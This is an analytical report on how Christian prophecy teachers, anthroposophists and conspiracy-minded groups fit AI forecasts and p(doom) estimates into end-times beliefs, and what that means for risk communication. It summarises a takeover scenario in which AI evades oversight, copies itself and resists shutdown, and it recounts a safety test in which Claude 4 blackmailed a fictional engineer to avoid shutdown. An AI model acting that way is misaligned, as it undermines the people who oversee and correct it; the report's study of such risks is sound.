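# How apocalyptic belief communities absorb AI forecasts, and what that implies for risk communication

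## Apocalyptic belief and AI forecasts: the ideas needed

Some Christian pastors now present news about artificial intelligence (AI) as evidence that the end of the present world is close. In Calvary Hanford's 2025 sermon text *Beast Blackmail*, pastor Gene Pensiero told a California congregation that AI "fits the bill" for a talking image that the Bible's Book of Revelation places in the final years of history. His evidence was a newspaper report of experts' warnings about deceptive behavior in models from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

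John of Patmos wrote Revelation in about 95 AD. In its thirteenth chapter, a beast rules the world and a second beast orders people to make an image of the first. The image gains the power to speak and to have anyone who refuses to worship it killed, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Dein (2020), in *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse*, contrasts readers who take the book as a literal description of the end, as Pensiero does, with readers who take it as an allegory against the Roman Empire, which the beast represents. The literal reading is common in the United States, where 59 percent of people in one survey after the attacks of September 2001 expected the events of Revelation to happen, but it also has Christian critics. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright calls speculation about the Antichrist (the final ruler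 whom many literal readers find in the beast) a "very American" concern. He also warns that AI endangers human flourishing.

### Apocalypticism and millenarianism

Apocalypticism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a decisive, foretold event. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation", and originally referred more to unveiling a hidden truth than to destruction. Dein distinguishes a religious form, in which God determines the future, from a secular form, in which natural events or human acts such as nuclear war bring about the end.

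The word "soon" is important in that definition. *Technology and the Christian 6* (Jueckstock, 2026), a July sermon by a preacher who also teaches programming, treats AI as the modern form of the beast and its speaking image, and so calls for discernment and trust in God. A listener could accept all of this without expecting the end soon. Pensiero's sermon, by contrast, ends with "Ready or not, Jesus is coming!"

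Millenarianism, which many scholars call "millennialism", is the expectation of a sudden, total change that brings a perfected world, usually for a chosen group. The name refers to the thousand years in Revelation 20, during which Christ reigns on earth with the people who refused to worship the beast's image or take its mark. A pastor who identifies the image with AI therefore makes refusing to worship AI part of what earns a place in that kingdom.

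Belief in a coming catastrophe and belief in a millennium, or perfected world, usually go together, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone who thinks AI will kill everybody expects a catastrophe with no perfected world after it. Someone who thinks AI will abolish disease and poverty within a few years expects something close to a millennium, perhaps without a catastrophe first.

Most scholarly definitions start from Norman Cohn (1915–2007), the historian of medieval heretics and rebels whose career CDAMM's *Norman Cohn* traces (CDAMM is the online *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*). In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, first published in 1957, Cohn picked out millenarian movements by the kind of salvation they expect. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, gives Cohn's list of five features in full. Four of them have a ready example in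 Pensiero, in *Prophecy Update #833*, a later talk in the same series as the sermon on the talking image:

- The salvation is collective, meaning that the faithful enjoy it as a body. Pensiero expects Christ to take the whole Church out of the world at once, in an event that believers call the rapture.
- It is earthly. Christ then comes back to set up a kingdom here and not in some other-worldly heaven.
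- It is imminent, which for Cohn means both soon and sudden. Pensiero passes on the work of Randy Kay, a Christian author who thinks 2028 to 2032 the most plausible window for the Tribulation, the years of suffering before Christ's return.
- It is total. The new order is perfect, and so much more than an improvement on the old one. The clearest example is in Revelation itself, where John sees "a new heaven and a new earth" after the first ones have passed away.
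- It is miraculous, because supernatural agents bring it about or help to. For Pensiero the agent is Jesus, and no human campaign could stand in.

Later scholars relaxed two items on this list. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, allows for salvation in heaven, on earth or in a blend of the two, because many believers expect a collective salvation in heaven. CDAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) explains that she also includes some secular movements, such as UFO groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene and change the world. Pensiero's scheme fits the list only if salvation can be heavenly, since the Church leaves the earth before any kingdom arrives on it.

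For AI, the change in who brings salvation matters more. If salvation requires a miracle, nobody who expects machines to transform the world can be a millenarian. If any agent with more than human power can bring it, a superintelligent machine (one that outperforms people at nearly everything) could qualify, and the comparison has to rest on the other four features. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* uses the term more loosely, as it acknowledges, for both the belief that technology will bring a golden age and the belief that technology will destroy the human race. This includes forecasts of extinction without salvation, which Cohn's definition would exclude.

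### How the end comes, and whether anyone can stop it

*Millenarianism*, another encyclopedia article, describes two Christian positions on when Christ returns relative to the thousand years. Premillennialists, including Pensiero, think he returns before the good age begins and that things get worse until then. Postmillennialists think he returns afterwards, once the faithful have built the good age themselves, by preaching or by force. A premillennialist can therefore take bad news as confirmation that events are on schedule, while a postmillennialist has to treat it as a setback.

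Those terms only fit people who are waiting for Christ. Wessinger proposed a pair that works for any tradition. In catastrophic millennialism, the present world is too corrupt to fix, and a disaster must destroy it before a perfect one can come. In progressive millennialism, people improve the world, following a divine or superhuman plan, until it becomes perfect. Both types end in salvation, which causes problems when people apply them to AI. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects humans and computers to merge, possibly by 2045, looks like a progressive millennialist. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction fits neither type, because they resemble a catastrophic millennialist but expect no new world after the disaster.

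In *The End of the World As We Know It* (1997), the folklorist Daniel Wojcik distinguished end-time beliefs by whether people can prevent the end. In unconditional apocalypticism the end is fixed, while in conditional apocalypticism it is coming but people can avert it if they act. Wojcik studied Roman Catholic followers of visionaries in New York who reported warnings from the Virgin Mary of a terrible punishment that prayer and repentance could hold back. Pensiero offered his congregation no way to avert the end. He told them "The Great Tribulation is coming" and asked them only to be ready.

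Wojcik's distinction separates people whom the other typologies group together, since two people may both expect a catastrophe while only one works to prevent it. Most public warnings about AI are conditional, in that they forecast disaster unless people act. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes possible disasters and then lists remedies, including kill switches for rogue systems and nine measures from the research organization RAND against the use of AI to make biological weapons. When preachers who believe the end is fixed borrow such a warning, they keep the disaster and drop the condition. For people who issue these warnings, the loss of that condition is probably the most important change a warning can undergo.

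Many people who expect the end of the world belong to no church. In *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Barkun calls their way of believing "improvisational millennialism". They assemble their end-time beliefs from religious, esoteric, scientific and conspiratorial sources instead of taking them from one tradition. One of Barkun's cases is Milton William Cooper, an American broadcaster whose book *Behold a Pale Horse* (1991) combined UFOs and secret societies under a title from Revelation. A pastor who wants to bring AI into end-time teaching has to find a verse for it, and other pastors can dispute the verse. Improvisers face no such check, so they can add a chatbot to beliefs about alien contact or a plot by the powerful, and drop it when they find something better.

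### What an AI forecast is

An AI forecast is a dated or probabilistic claim about what AI will be able to do or cause, including human extinction. Forecasts can be timelines, probabilities or scenarios, and a single sentence can mix them.

A timeline attaches a date to an event. CDAMM's entry on technology includes two older examples. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected intelligence greater than human by 2030 at the latest, and Kurzweil dates the merger of humans and machines to 2045. More recently, in early September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than ten percent. That timeline ends in 2036.

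That forecast also shows how quickly such claims reach religious readers. *AI takeover*, in the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now, covered it on September 15. Three days later, *What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026) reported the same odds in Baptist News Global, along with the story of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned after three years of research at two leading AI companies.

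The ten percent is a probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). Axios collected several of these estimates in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10 to 25 percent, Elon Musk about 20 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no figure but thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

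Part of the spread in these estimates arises because some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. There is no obvious way to resolve the rest, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". An average of these guesses should not be treated as a measurement, and not knowing the probability is no evidence that it is low.

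A scenario describes, step by step, how a bad outcome would come about. In the one that Axios set out, an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself faster than people can understand them, an idea that goes back to the 1960s, when Irving John Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". If the resulting system's goals differ from human goals, it evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. It might then attack the infrastructure that people depend on, or develop biological or chemical weapons. Disaster could also come without the AI rebelling, if people used a very powerful AI as a weapon. The story could go differently at any step, and Axios listed abilities that AI would still have to improve a great deal for the worst version to happen, such as long-term planning and hiding its actions.

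A forecast and a prophecy can look much alike. Kay's window for the Tribulation, 2028 to 2032, is a hedged range of years, like many AI timelines. Forecasts and prophecies differ in where their dates come from. Kay derived his from the "seventy weeks" in the Book of Daniel, a saying about a fig tree in the Gospel of Matthew and the founding of Israel in 1948, while Kurzweil extrapolated his from the steady doubling of computer power. Kurzweil's extrapolation may be a poor one, but anyone can check whether computers are still getting faster at the rate it assumes.

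### Two questions

In this report, absorption means that an end-time community takes an outside forecast and makes it a sign within its own scheme of belief. The 2025 sermon is a small example, though it absorbed a warning rather than a dated forecast. Pensiero had read in *The Times of India* that Anthropic's Claude 4, threatened with being shut down, blackmailed an engineer over an extramarital affair. In *Prophecy Update #826*, the podcast version, Pensiero asked listeners what they would do if an AI chatbot tried to blackmail them, and said that one engineer had faced exactly that. The engineer was a fictional character in a safety test that Anthropic had designed and made public. By the time the story reached the congregation, the test was being described as a real event, which the sermon likened to the image of the beast.

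Pensiero's church does limit such claims. In Calvary Hanford's *Terminators*, a 2024 talk about a US-funded report on "uncontrollable" AI, the speaker told the congregation that such news is not definite fulfillment of prophecy, only what one would expect as "setting the stage". Such a loose claim is hard to refute, and how much weight believers give it varies considerably from teacher to teacher.

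The other question is whether the forecasters are themselves an apocalyptic belief community. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has described the hopes of Kurzweil and others as descended from religious promises of salvation. *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, compares the usual story of AI doom with a standard millenarian plot, which opens with a corrupt present and a prophetic warning.

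A preacher can present a careful forecast as a sign of the end times, so religious use of a forecast does not show that it is unsound. Forecasters could also share every habit of a millenarian sect and still be right about the danger, because how people come to a belief does not determine whether it is true.

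## How Christian end-times teachers fit AI into prophecy

Other preachers and ministries do with AI much what Pensiero did, and in much the same order. Their method has five steps:

1. The prophecy contains a role that nobody has filled yet, such as the talking image.
2. Something happens in the outside world that seems to fit the role.
3. The teacher cites secular experts, who have no religious motive for what they say.
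4. The teacher gives AI a part in the prophecy, usually with a hedge.
5. The teacher tells believers how to respond.

Teachers rarely set the steps out like this. The list is reconstructed from sermons, ministry websites and journalism, which show how teachers argue but not how many of their listeners agree.

### The unfilled role in Revelation 13

End-times teachers base most of their argument on a few short phrases about the talking image and the mark. In the New King James translation, which several of them use, the phrases are "give breath to the image", "both speak" and "no one may buy or sell". The mark goes on the right hand or forehead. These teachers usually call the first beast the Antichrist and the second the False Prophet. The word "antichrist" comes from the letters of John and does not occur in Revelation. The Catholic ministry Word on Fire points out that popular tradition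 merges the beast and the antichrist into one figure, although the biblical text is not entirely clear about this.

Anyone who reads these verses literally has to explain how an image could talk, and how it could know who was refusing to worship in every country at once. Schmidt (2024) writes that earlier scholars could only attribute this to Satan's supernatural power, but that AI now offers "a feasible methodology". The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and the De-Evolution of Democracy*, was written for the Pre-Trib Research Center, an American group that expects the rapture before the Tribulation. Schmidt also quotes David Levy, another prophecy writer, who found commentators split over whether the image would be alive or only seem alive, "similar to a computerized figure".

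Levy adds that religious impostors in the first century used ventriloquism and other tricks to win followers. That may be enough explanation for readers who think John was writing about Rome, and on their reading the verse does not refer to a later machine. Readers who expect the image to appear in the future, on a world scale, need another explanation. AI gives them one, because the strangest part of the chapter no longer requires a miracle.

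The role is also broad. It calls for speech, a way to identify dissenters and control over payments, so news about any of these can seem to fit. Schmidt cites China's surveillance cameras, which he puts at more than 700 million, and the microchips that over 3,000 people in Sweden carried under their skin by 2018. The Texas pastor Jimmy Evans goes beyond the chapter in Tipping Point Prophecy Update's *The Counterfeit God* (2026), where he matches technologies to attributes of God: Mark Zuckerberg's AI avatar to being everywhere, Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink to being all-powerful, and Chinese predictive surveillance to knowing everything. A match with such a broad description is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the development.

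### One example from start to finish

*Oxford Scholar Warns of AI's Spiritual and Societal Risks*, published on June 22, 2026 by the American prophecy organization Endtime Ministries, uses the whole method in a few paragraphs. It begins as ordinary news, reporting an interview that John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford who defends Christianity in public debate, gave to The Telegraph. Lennox said AI is not evil in itself but warned that it could become a tool for manipulation, surveillance and totalitarian control "if left unchecked". The interview is the outside event, and the headline presents Lennox as the expert by calling him an "Oxford Scholar", although the text adds that he is a Christian apologist.

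Under the heading "Prophetic Perspective", the writer brings in two prophecies. One is Daniel 12:4, where an angel tells Daniel that at the time of the end "knowledge shall be increased". As evidence that this is happening now, the writer cites the futurist Buckminster Fuller, who thought human knowledge was doubling about every hundred years in 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. The writer then gives a doubling time of 12 or 13 months by 1982, followed by estimates of days or hours from unnamed sources, without explaining how anyone measured this. Knowledge has grown in most generations since Daniel, so the verse would have suited nearly all of them.

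The other prophecy is Revelation 13, reduced to a "future global system" with central control over buying and selling. This version omits the image and the compulsory worship, and it fits a story about surveillance better than the full chapter does.

The writer then concedes that the Bible "does not specifically mention artificial intelligence", but says such technologies "could provide tools that future world leaders may utilize". It is hard to imagine what evidence could refute the second claim.

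Finally, the writer tells believers that humanity's greatest problem is spiritual, and that they should have confidence in Christ, who will return and overthrow the kingdoms of the world. Lennox's "if left unchecked" implied that somebody could check the technology. By the last paragraph, the writer has dropped that condition and listed "increasing trust in human solutions" among the things that are wrong with mankind. A reader who accepts this could see an attempt to regulate AI as another symptom of humanity's spiritual problem.

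The ministry posted items on an Ebola outbreak in Congo and a United Nations push for global taxes the same afternoon. AI was one of several signs it presented that day, and its method of fitting news into prophecy hardly depends on anything particular to AI.

### Experts as witnesses

Preachers find experts useful to cite because experts have nothing to gain if Revelation is true. In *Tipping Point Quick Hits (06.01.23)*, Evans (2023) reproduced a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He stressed that the signatories included executives of OpenAI and DeepMind, so the worry was no longer confined to "outsiders like me".

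In *The Rise of AI and the Future of the Church*, the study guide to an October sermon, Cornerstone Chapel pastor Austin Hamrick (2025) cites OpenAI's Sam Altman asking Congress for regulation, and the AI expert Gary Marcus and Elon Musk calling for a six-month pause. He then cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari on sacred texts written by a non-human intelligence before turning to Revelation 13. *When AI Promises Salvation, Christians Should Pay Attention*, an opinion piece in The Dallas Express, moves straight from Yampolskiy's warning that superintelligence might invent new bioweapons to "The Image of the Beast That Speaks".

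Preachers who want to present AI as a false god can quote technology leaders, some of whom have used religious language themselves. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Hinton has called the technology "godlike" and Altman has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky".

Some end-times teachers do not rely on experts for their authority. Brandon Biggs, the subject of The Christian Post's *Brandon Biggs warns against ‘AI metamorphosis’* (2026), is a YouTuber whose credential is his claim to have predicted the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. He still takes his term for the danger, "Super Intelligence", from the AI industry.

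Lennox states the reasoning behind the use of experts in an article in The Times, quoted in Evangelicals Now's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025). He asks whether people who take scientists' warnings about AI seriously should "not also take seriously Biblical predictions". The warnings and the predictions need different evidence. Engineers who have watched models deceive their testers have grounds for saying that AI is dangerous, but no special grounds for saying that a writer in about 95 AD foresaw it. The experts whom Evans and Hamrick cite were not saying so.

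Lennox's example was *Life 3.0*, a book in which the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a totalitarian world government that makes everyone wear a "security bracelet". Lennox compared this to Revelation 13 and asked, "Could this be a diabolical AI system?" The podcast Chronicles of the End Times makes the same comparison, adding that the bracelet can release a lethal toxin, and presents it as insight into how leading scientists view the future. But Tegmark's bracelet is part of an invented scenario. Anyone who imagines a total tyranny will probably give it a way to identify people and punish those who resist, as John did in Revelation.

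Lennox is also a poor neutral witness. He was already discussing Revelation and AI in Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?* (2020), more than two years before ChatGPT. The Singju Post (2026), introducing an interview about his book *God, AI and the End of History*, describes Revelation as the book's framework for understanding modern technology. So when Endtime Ministries follows Lennox's warnings with Revelation 13, some of what looks like outside confirmation comes from a fellow believer who already interprets AI through Revelation.

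AI forecasts may in turn strengthen belief in prophecy. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article of October 11, describes Joseph Hutchinson, who preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson preached on AI and Revelation because his congregation kept asking, and he says they are more anxious about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy. He told Higgins that when people hear experts projecting doom, they conclude that the preacher "must have been right, and the Bible must be right".

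If Hutchinson is right, a public warning about AI can strengthen belief in prophecy without any preacher quoting it. But this is one pastor's flattering impression of his own congregation. Higgins also describes pastors who respond quite differently, using their churches to press for a say in how AI affects their communities.

### Tool, image or Antichrist

Most teachers do not say that AI is the Antichrist. In his blog post *Is AI the Antichrist?* (2026), the evangelist Greg Laurie answers no, because the Antichrist will be "a real, literal person". He thinks it "very possible" that AI will be part of the end times, since advances in robots and AI make a talking image easier to believe in. *Will AI Power the Mark of the Beast System?* (2025), published anonymously by Learn Bible Prophecy, also answers no, because the Antichrist has to be a human being with will and moral accountability.

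A literal reading therefore makes it easier to cast AI as the image of the beast than as the Antichrist. The image has to talk, which a machine can do, but Revelation 13 calls 666 "the number of a man". Charisma magazine's *Could the Antichrist Be Artificial Intelligence Instead of a Real Person?* nevertheless raised the possibility of an AI Antichrist. It was about the pastor Mark Biltz, whose evidence included a headline on "creepy AI" that would spot shoplifters before they stole anything.

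Evans makes one of the strongest claims. *Artificial Intelligence, the Antichrist and the End Times* (DeSoto) quotes him as saying that the commercial arrival of AI in 2023 was "announcing the arrival of the Antichrist". Even here, he treats AI as a sign of the Antichrist's arrival, not as the Antichrist himself. In *From Stargate to Big Brother, Part 1* (Evans, 2025), he and his guest Billy Crone gave a similar supporting role to Stargate, the $500 billion AI program that Trump announced at the start of his second term.

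| Teacher | Part given to AI | Advice to believers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endtime Ministries | Possible tools for future world leaders | Trust Christ and do not fear technology |
| Schmidt | A likely means of animating the image and finding those who refuse to worship it | Convert others, study current events, influence the people around you |
| Evans | Infrastructure for the Antichrist's surveillance state | Be a "restraining influence" by speaking out |
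| Hamrick | A possible part in the deception of the last days; a demonic spirit will animate the image | Less screen time, more Bible, prayer for discernment |
| Laurie | Possibly part of the end times, but not the Antichrist | Use AI as a tool, never in place of God |

Schmidt's hedges soften his claims less than they seem to. He writes that the Antichrist's government will use highly developed AI "in all probability", but elsewhere that there is "little doubt" or "no doubt" that AI will play a major role. He also asks whether AI is "the actual way" in which the image will come to apparent life, and leaves the answer to God in the Tribulation. A careful reader of the paper will see that this question is open, but someone who hears it summarized from a pulpit may well remember only the "no doubt".

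Schmidt's paper also shows how a forecast, rather than a news story, can enter the scheme. He takes a ladder of ten levels of AI from a YouTube video. Machines become self-aware at level five, and at the top humans and AI together become like gods, immortal and omnipotent. Schmidt accepts the middle of the ladder because level five "opens the door" to Revelation 13 and anything beyond it makes the prophecy "absolutely attainable". He rejects the immortality at the top because the Letter to the Hebrews teaches that people are appointed to die once. He keeps the parts of the forecast that support the prophecy and rejects what conflicts with scripture, without considering whether the video is a reliable source.

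Schmidt's timetable also rules out AI killing everyone, because people must be alive after the Tribulation. In his account, a quarter of the world's population dies in the first half of the Tribulation, but a third of the Jewish people and some Gentile believers survive all of it, and Christ then reigns on earth for a thousand years. By his count, at least 1,007 years must pass before Satan's final punishment. Teachers with such a timetable can quote an extinction warning as a sign of the times, but they cannot accept it as stated. They turn it into a warning about tyranny, which calls for different precautions.

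### Advice to believers

Most of the advice is about personal devotion, even when the evidence was about public policy. Hamrick mentions the experts' call for a pause and a California bill to keep children away from unsafe chatbots, which the governor vetoed, but none of his six recommendations is to support either. Some of the advice is sound whether or not the world is ending soon. Hamrick reports with concern that 72 percent of American teenagers say they have used chatbots as companions, and Laurie objects to people turning to AI instead of God for guidance and companionship.

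The order of events also gives believers less reason to fear the mark. Hamrick says that the technology for it is "already here, but Christians will not be here" when people receive it, because the rapture comes first. Schmidt reassures people with microchips in their hands that a chip today cannot be the mark, because the mark arrives only at the midpoint of the Tribulation, and the technology may have changed by then. This timing also protects the prophecy, since AI could turn out to be the wrong candidate without discrediting it.

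Evans and Schmidt still leave people something to do. Evans takes his "restraining influence" from 2 Thessalonians 2 and explains it as "speaking truth while we still can". Schmidt writes that the pace toward the Antichrist's government will quicken unless America and the world change greatly. In Wojcik's terms, both think the end is fixed, but people seem able to influence how fast it comes. This falls short of claiming that people can prevent an AI disaster, but it is not pure resignation.

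### How the role changes hands

Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* (2026), by an evangelical commentary group in Texas, lists earlier candidates for Antichrist. When John wrote, the likely one was the emperor Domitian, and until Constantine, Christians often suspected whoever ruled Rome. Martin Luther came to see the pope as the Antichrist, and more recent generations have proposed Hitler and Stalin. The Forum's explanation is that Satan does not know when the end will come, so he must always keep a suitable person ready. A secular explanation is that each candidate dies without the world ending, so believers can apply the same description to someone else.

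Teachers' choice of villain also seems to depend on their politics. Schmidt, writing during Joe Biden's presidency, presents Biden's policies as part of a decline that is bringing the Antichrist's government closer. Evans and Crone, discussing a vast AI program that Trump had announced, describe themselves as Trump supporters and say they are not accusing him of intentionally helping the Antichrist. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with teachers looking for the villain among their political opponents.

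Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, describes the Antichrist as someone who gains power by warning about dangers such as AI. He has lectured on the subject in San Francisco, Paris and, in March 2026, Rome. According to the Denison Forum, Thiel argues that the Antichrist will use fear of nuclear war, climate change and above all AI to promise security in exchange for devotion, and that people will willingly submit to a single world government. Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that the Antichrist would take over by talking "about existential risk nonstop" and saying that this is what needs to be regulated.

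Evans would therefore treat someone who signs a statement on extinction risk as a witness, while to Thiel the same signature would look like the Antichrist's method. Both readings rest on the world government that literal readers find in Revelation 13, so the chapter can't be used to decide which is right. Hamrick cites Altman's call for an American or global regulator as evidence of danger, and elsewhere accuses the World Economic Forum of seeking a one-world government. A listener could easily combine the two readings and conclude that the global regulator is itself the sign of the end times.

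Thiel's lectures are closer to a warning against people who want to restrain AI than a warning against AI itself. Short summaries mostly lose this distinction. For example, the National Catholic Reporter wrote that Thiel has argued "that AI could help bring about the Antichrist", which sounds like a warning against the technology.

Critics have turned the accusation back on Thiel. A commentary from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college notes that Palantir is a chief supplier of government surveillance, and asks whether he is "exposing the Antichrist, or announcing it". The Catholic newspaper Avvenire called Thiel "an agent of chaos". The Denison Forum objects that Thiel blames the Antichrist for spreading fear while stirring up many of the same fears himself.

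Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025) treats the end-times genre as a joke. The blogger had given a talk called "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation" at a forecasting conference in Berkeley, and complains that other lecturers on the subject don't even reveal who the Antichrist is. The joke works because the rules for matching AI to prophecy are so loose that almost anyone can do it.

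### Christian critics

According to The Christian Post's account of a December 2026 podcast, N. T. Wright objects to the kind of theology that produces these readings and ties the search for an Antichrist to "dispensational speculation". Dispensationalism is a form of premillennialism that divides history into distinct eras and usually places the rapture before the Tribulation. Schmidt's paper is an example, with a "Church Age" that pauses the prophetic calendar between two verses of Daniel. Wright says Britain has almost none of this. He is probably overstating, since John Lennox's website advertises a book by an Oxford professor on AI, the Antichrist and the end times.

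Wright was answering a listener in Washington, D.C., who feared that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and compared AI to the Tower of Babel. He recalled the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s, the protests, and the great powers' agreement to prevent such a war. This is weak reassurance about AI, because surviving one danger does not make another small. It is more useful as advice, because the people who protested and made agreements acted as though they could reduce the danger. Wright wants Christians to pray for wise leaders and a wise use of technology, and to refuse to hand their responsibility for the world over to AI.

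The Denison Forum accepts that the end will come as foretold but objects to looking for clues about when. Jesus says in Matthew 24 that only God the Father knows the time, and the Forum reads the wars and famines listed there as a reason not to be afraid rather than a way to predict the end. It argues that Christians have nothing to fear, because either the present troubles will pass or they mark the end and Jesus will soon return. This is a good argument against panic, but it leaves out the case that matters most for AI policy, a disaster that kills a great many people without ending the world.

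The British charity CARE comes closest to combining belief in a fixed end with practical concern about AI. In *Is AI the end of the world?*, Wells discusses the dangers of AI at length, including loss of control, careless deployment and deliberate misuse. He correctly describes Claude's blackmail as part of a safety test with an invented affair, though Pensiero's congregation did not hear either fact. Wells is sure that the world will end, but "It is just not going to come through the medium of AI", because only God can bring it about. No evidence about AI could change that conclusion. He accepts that the dangers might be a sign of Christ's return, and still asks for guardrails because sinful people build and use the machines.

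CARE also advises preachers on the forecasts themselves. Its *AI Toolkit* describes three stories that people regularly hear about AI: that it will transform life as the printing press did, that it will end the human race, and that it is overhyped. The toolkit tells preachers not to embrace any of them uncritically, and suggests explaining the key concepts at the start of a talk because some of the congregation will find AI confusing.

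## How esoteric, New Age and conspiracy-minded groups use AI

Barkun's improvisers can interpret an AI forecast through much the same steps as the Christian teachers, but their beliefs give AI no fixed role. Some describe it as the enemy, and others say it will awaken humanity.

### Why rejection helps a claim

Because these believers have no scripture to settle arguments, they need another way to decide which claims to trust. Barkun argues in *A Culture of Conspiracy* that they favor "stigmatized knowledge", meaning claims they regard as proven even though universities, scientists and other official judges of truth have dismissed them. Some of it is supposedly forgotten wisdom, such as the lore of Atlantis. Some is alchemy or astrology, which scientists abandoned, or alien abduction, which they rejected. The most important kind is knowledge that the authorities supposedly hide. Barkun noticed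 that believers tend to see the other kinds as suppressed too, because suppression always explains why the experts disagree. They then treat an official denial as evidence for the claim.

AI forecasts are an odd fit for this way of thinking because they are public. The heads of AI companies warn openly that their technology could be catastrophic, and newspapers print the odds they give. To turn such a warning into stigmatized knowledge, somebody has to add a secret, such as that a spirit is at work in the machine, that the warning is cover for a plot, or that the chatbot is already conscious and its makers are hiding it. Believers can then treat experts who reject the secret as part of the cover-up, and those who only warn about AI as having let some of the truth slip out. This lets improvisers use experts of any opinion, whereas prophecy teachers need respectable ones.

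In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) describe what they call the "anti-Garland test", after Alex Garland, who wrote the film *Ex Machina*. A chatbot passes if it repeatedly says it is not conscious and the user concludes that it is conscious and lying. A company that trains its chatbot to deny having a mind may therefore give such users what they see as proof that it has one.

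### AI as a hostile power

One of the oldest hostile readings of AI comes from anthroposophy, an esoteric movement founded by the Austrian Rudolf Steiner (1861–1925) and best known for its Waldorf schools. Steiner used the name Ahriman, the evil spirit of Zoroastrianism, for a being who draws people toward materialism and cold, mechanical thinking. In lectures in 1919 he said that Ahriman would appear in the West in human form before much of the third millennium had passed. In 1921 he described a future earth covered by a web of spider-like automatons with immense intellect.

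Some anthroposophists now see the internet and AI as preparation for Ahriman's arrival. In *Humanity's Last Stand* (2018), the Filipino activist Nicanor Perlas discusses AI-risk researchers' arguments about superintelligence alongside Steiner's teaching, and looks to anthroposophy for a response. Steiner said Ahriman would incarnate as a human, so AI is easier to cast as Ahriman's instrument than as Ahriman himself. Similarly, most pastors stop short of calling AI the Antichrist. The match between AI and Ahriman is also about as loose as the Christian one, since Ahriman is a spirit of mechanical thinking and nearly any machine that replaces human judgment would fit.

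Steiner taught that nobody could prevent Ahriman's incarnation, but that people could limit the damage by recognizing him for what he was. In Wojcik's terms, the event is fixed but its outcome is conditional. An anthroposophist can therefore take a warning about AI as a reason to act, although the action may be spiritual rather than political.

Joe Allen keeps more of the original forecast than Schmidt does. Allen covers transhumanism, the movement to enhance or surpass the human body through technology, for *War Room*, the show of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. His book *Dark Aeon* (2023) presents transhumanism as a rival religion and resistance to it as a spiritual war, and it draws on the argument that a superintelligent machine could exterminate humanity. Unlike Schmidt, Allen has not committed to a timetable that requires survivors, so he can use the extinction argument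 roughly in its original form and add that the people building the machine serve something dark. The argument about machines does not depend on that spiritual claim, so readers can judge the two separately.

Some writers also mix these traditions. Bernstein reports in the New York Times article *Could AI be the next Jesus?* (2026) that the English writer Paul Kingsnorth expects technological progress to produce beings that are "very Antichrist-like". Kingsnorth is an Orthodox Christian, but he has also borrowed Steiner's Ahriman in his essays about the internet, which is the kind of mixing Barkun had in mind.

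Seeing demons in AI requires even less of a theory. Zack Duncan, a Christian author quoted by Al-Sibai in *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic*, asked Microsoft's image generator for Bible scenes in which Satan is defeated. It returned cartoonish pictures, and he suspected that a demonic influence was protecting Satan from bad publicity. Al-Sibai explains that Microsoft's filters react to the word "Satan", and Duncan could get around the problem by rewording his requests. All chatbots and image generators make strange mistakes, so people who treat these as signs of a demon will keep finding more.

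Evidence from outside the English-speaking world is thin. In *Uncovering Conspiratorial Narratives within Arabic Online Content*, Mohdeb, Laifa and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,641 Arabic texts from Facebook and one blog, which supplied 24 percent of them. They used software to group the texts into topics by shared words, then sorted the topics into six categories of conspiracy theory, one of them apocalyptic. Typical words in the end-time topic include the Mahdi (the redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end), "the Hour" and Syria. Another topic combines earthquakes, weather weapons, brain control and HAARP, an American research program on the upper atmosphere. After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, some people blamed HAARP or a secret American weapon.

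AI is not among the topics. The collection ends in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too early to capture much of the reaction. The study shows that a mysterious foreign technology such as HAARP can easily find a place in Arabic conspiracy theories, some of them close to end-time prophecy. AI may well have found a place in them since, but this study can't show it.

### What makes people suspicious of AI

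All of these examples come from writers and preachers who had made up their minds. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, tested what makes ordinary people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about AI. In four studies with 1,897 participants in total, they measured agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as that AI intentionally collects information to control humanity. In the first study, half of the statements described plots by people and half described plots by AI itself. Participants who believed one kind tended to believe the other, so the researchers treated them as a single belief.

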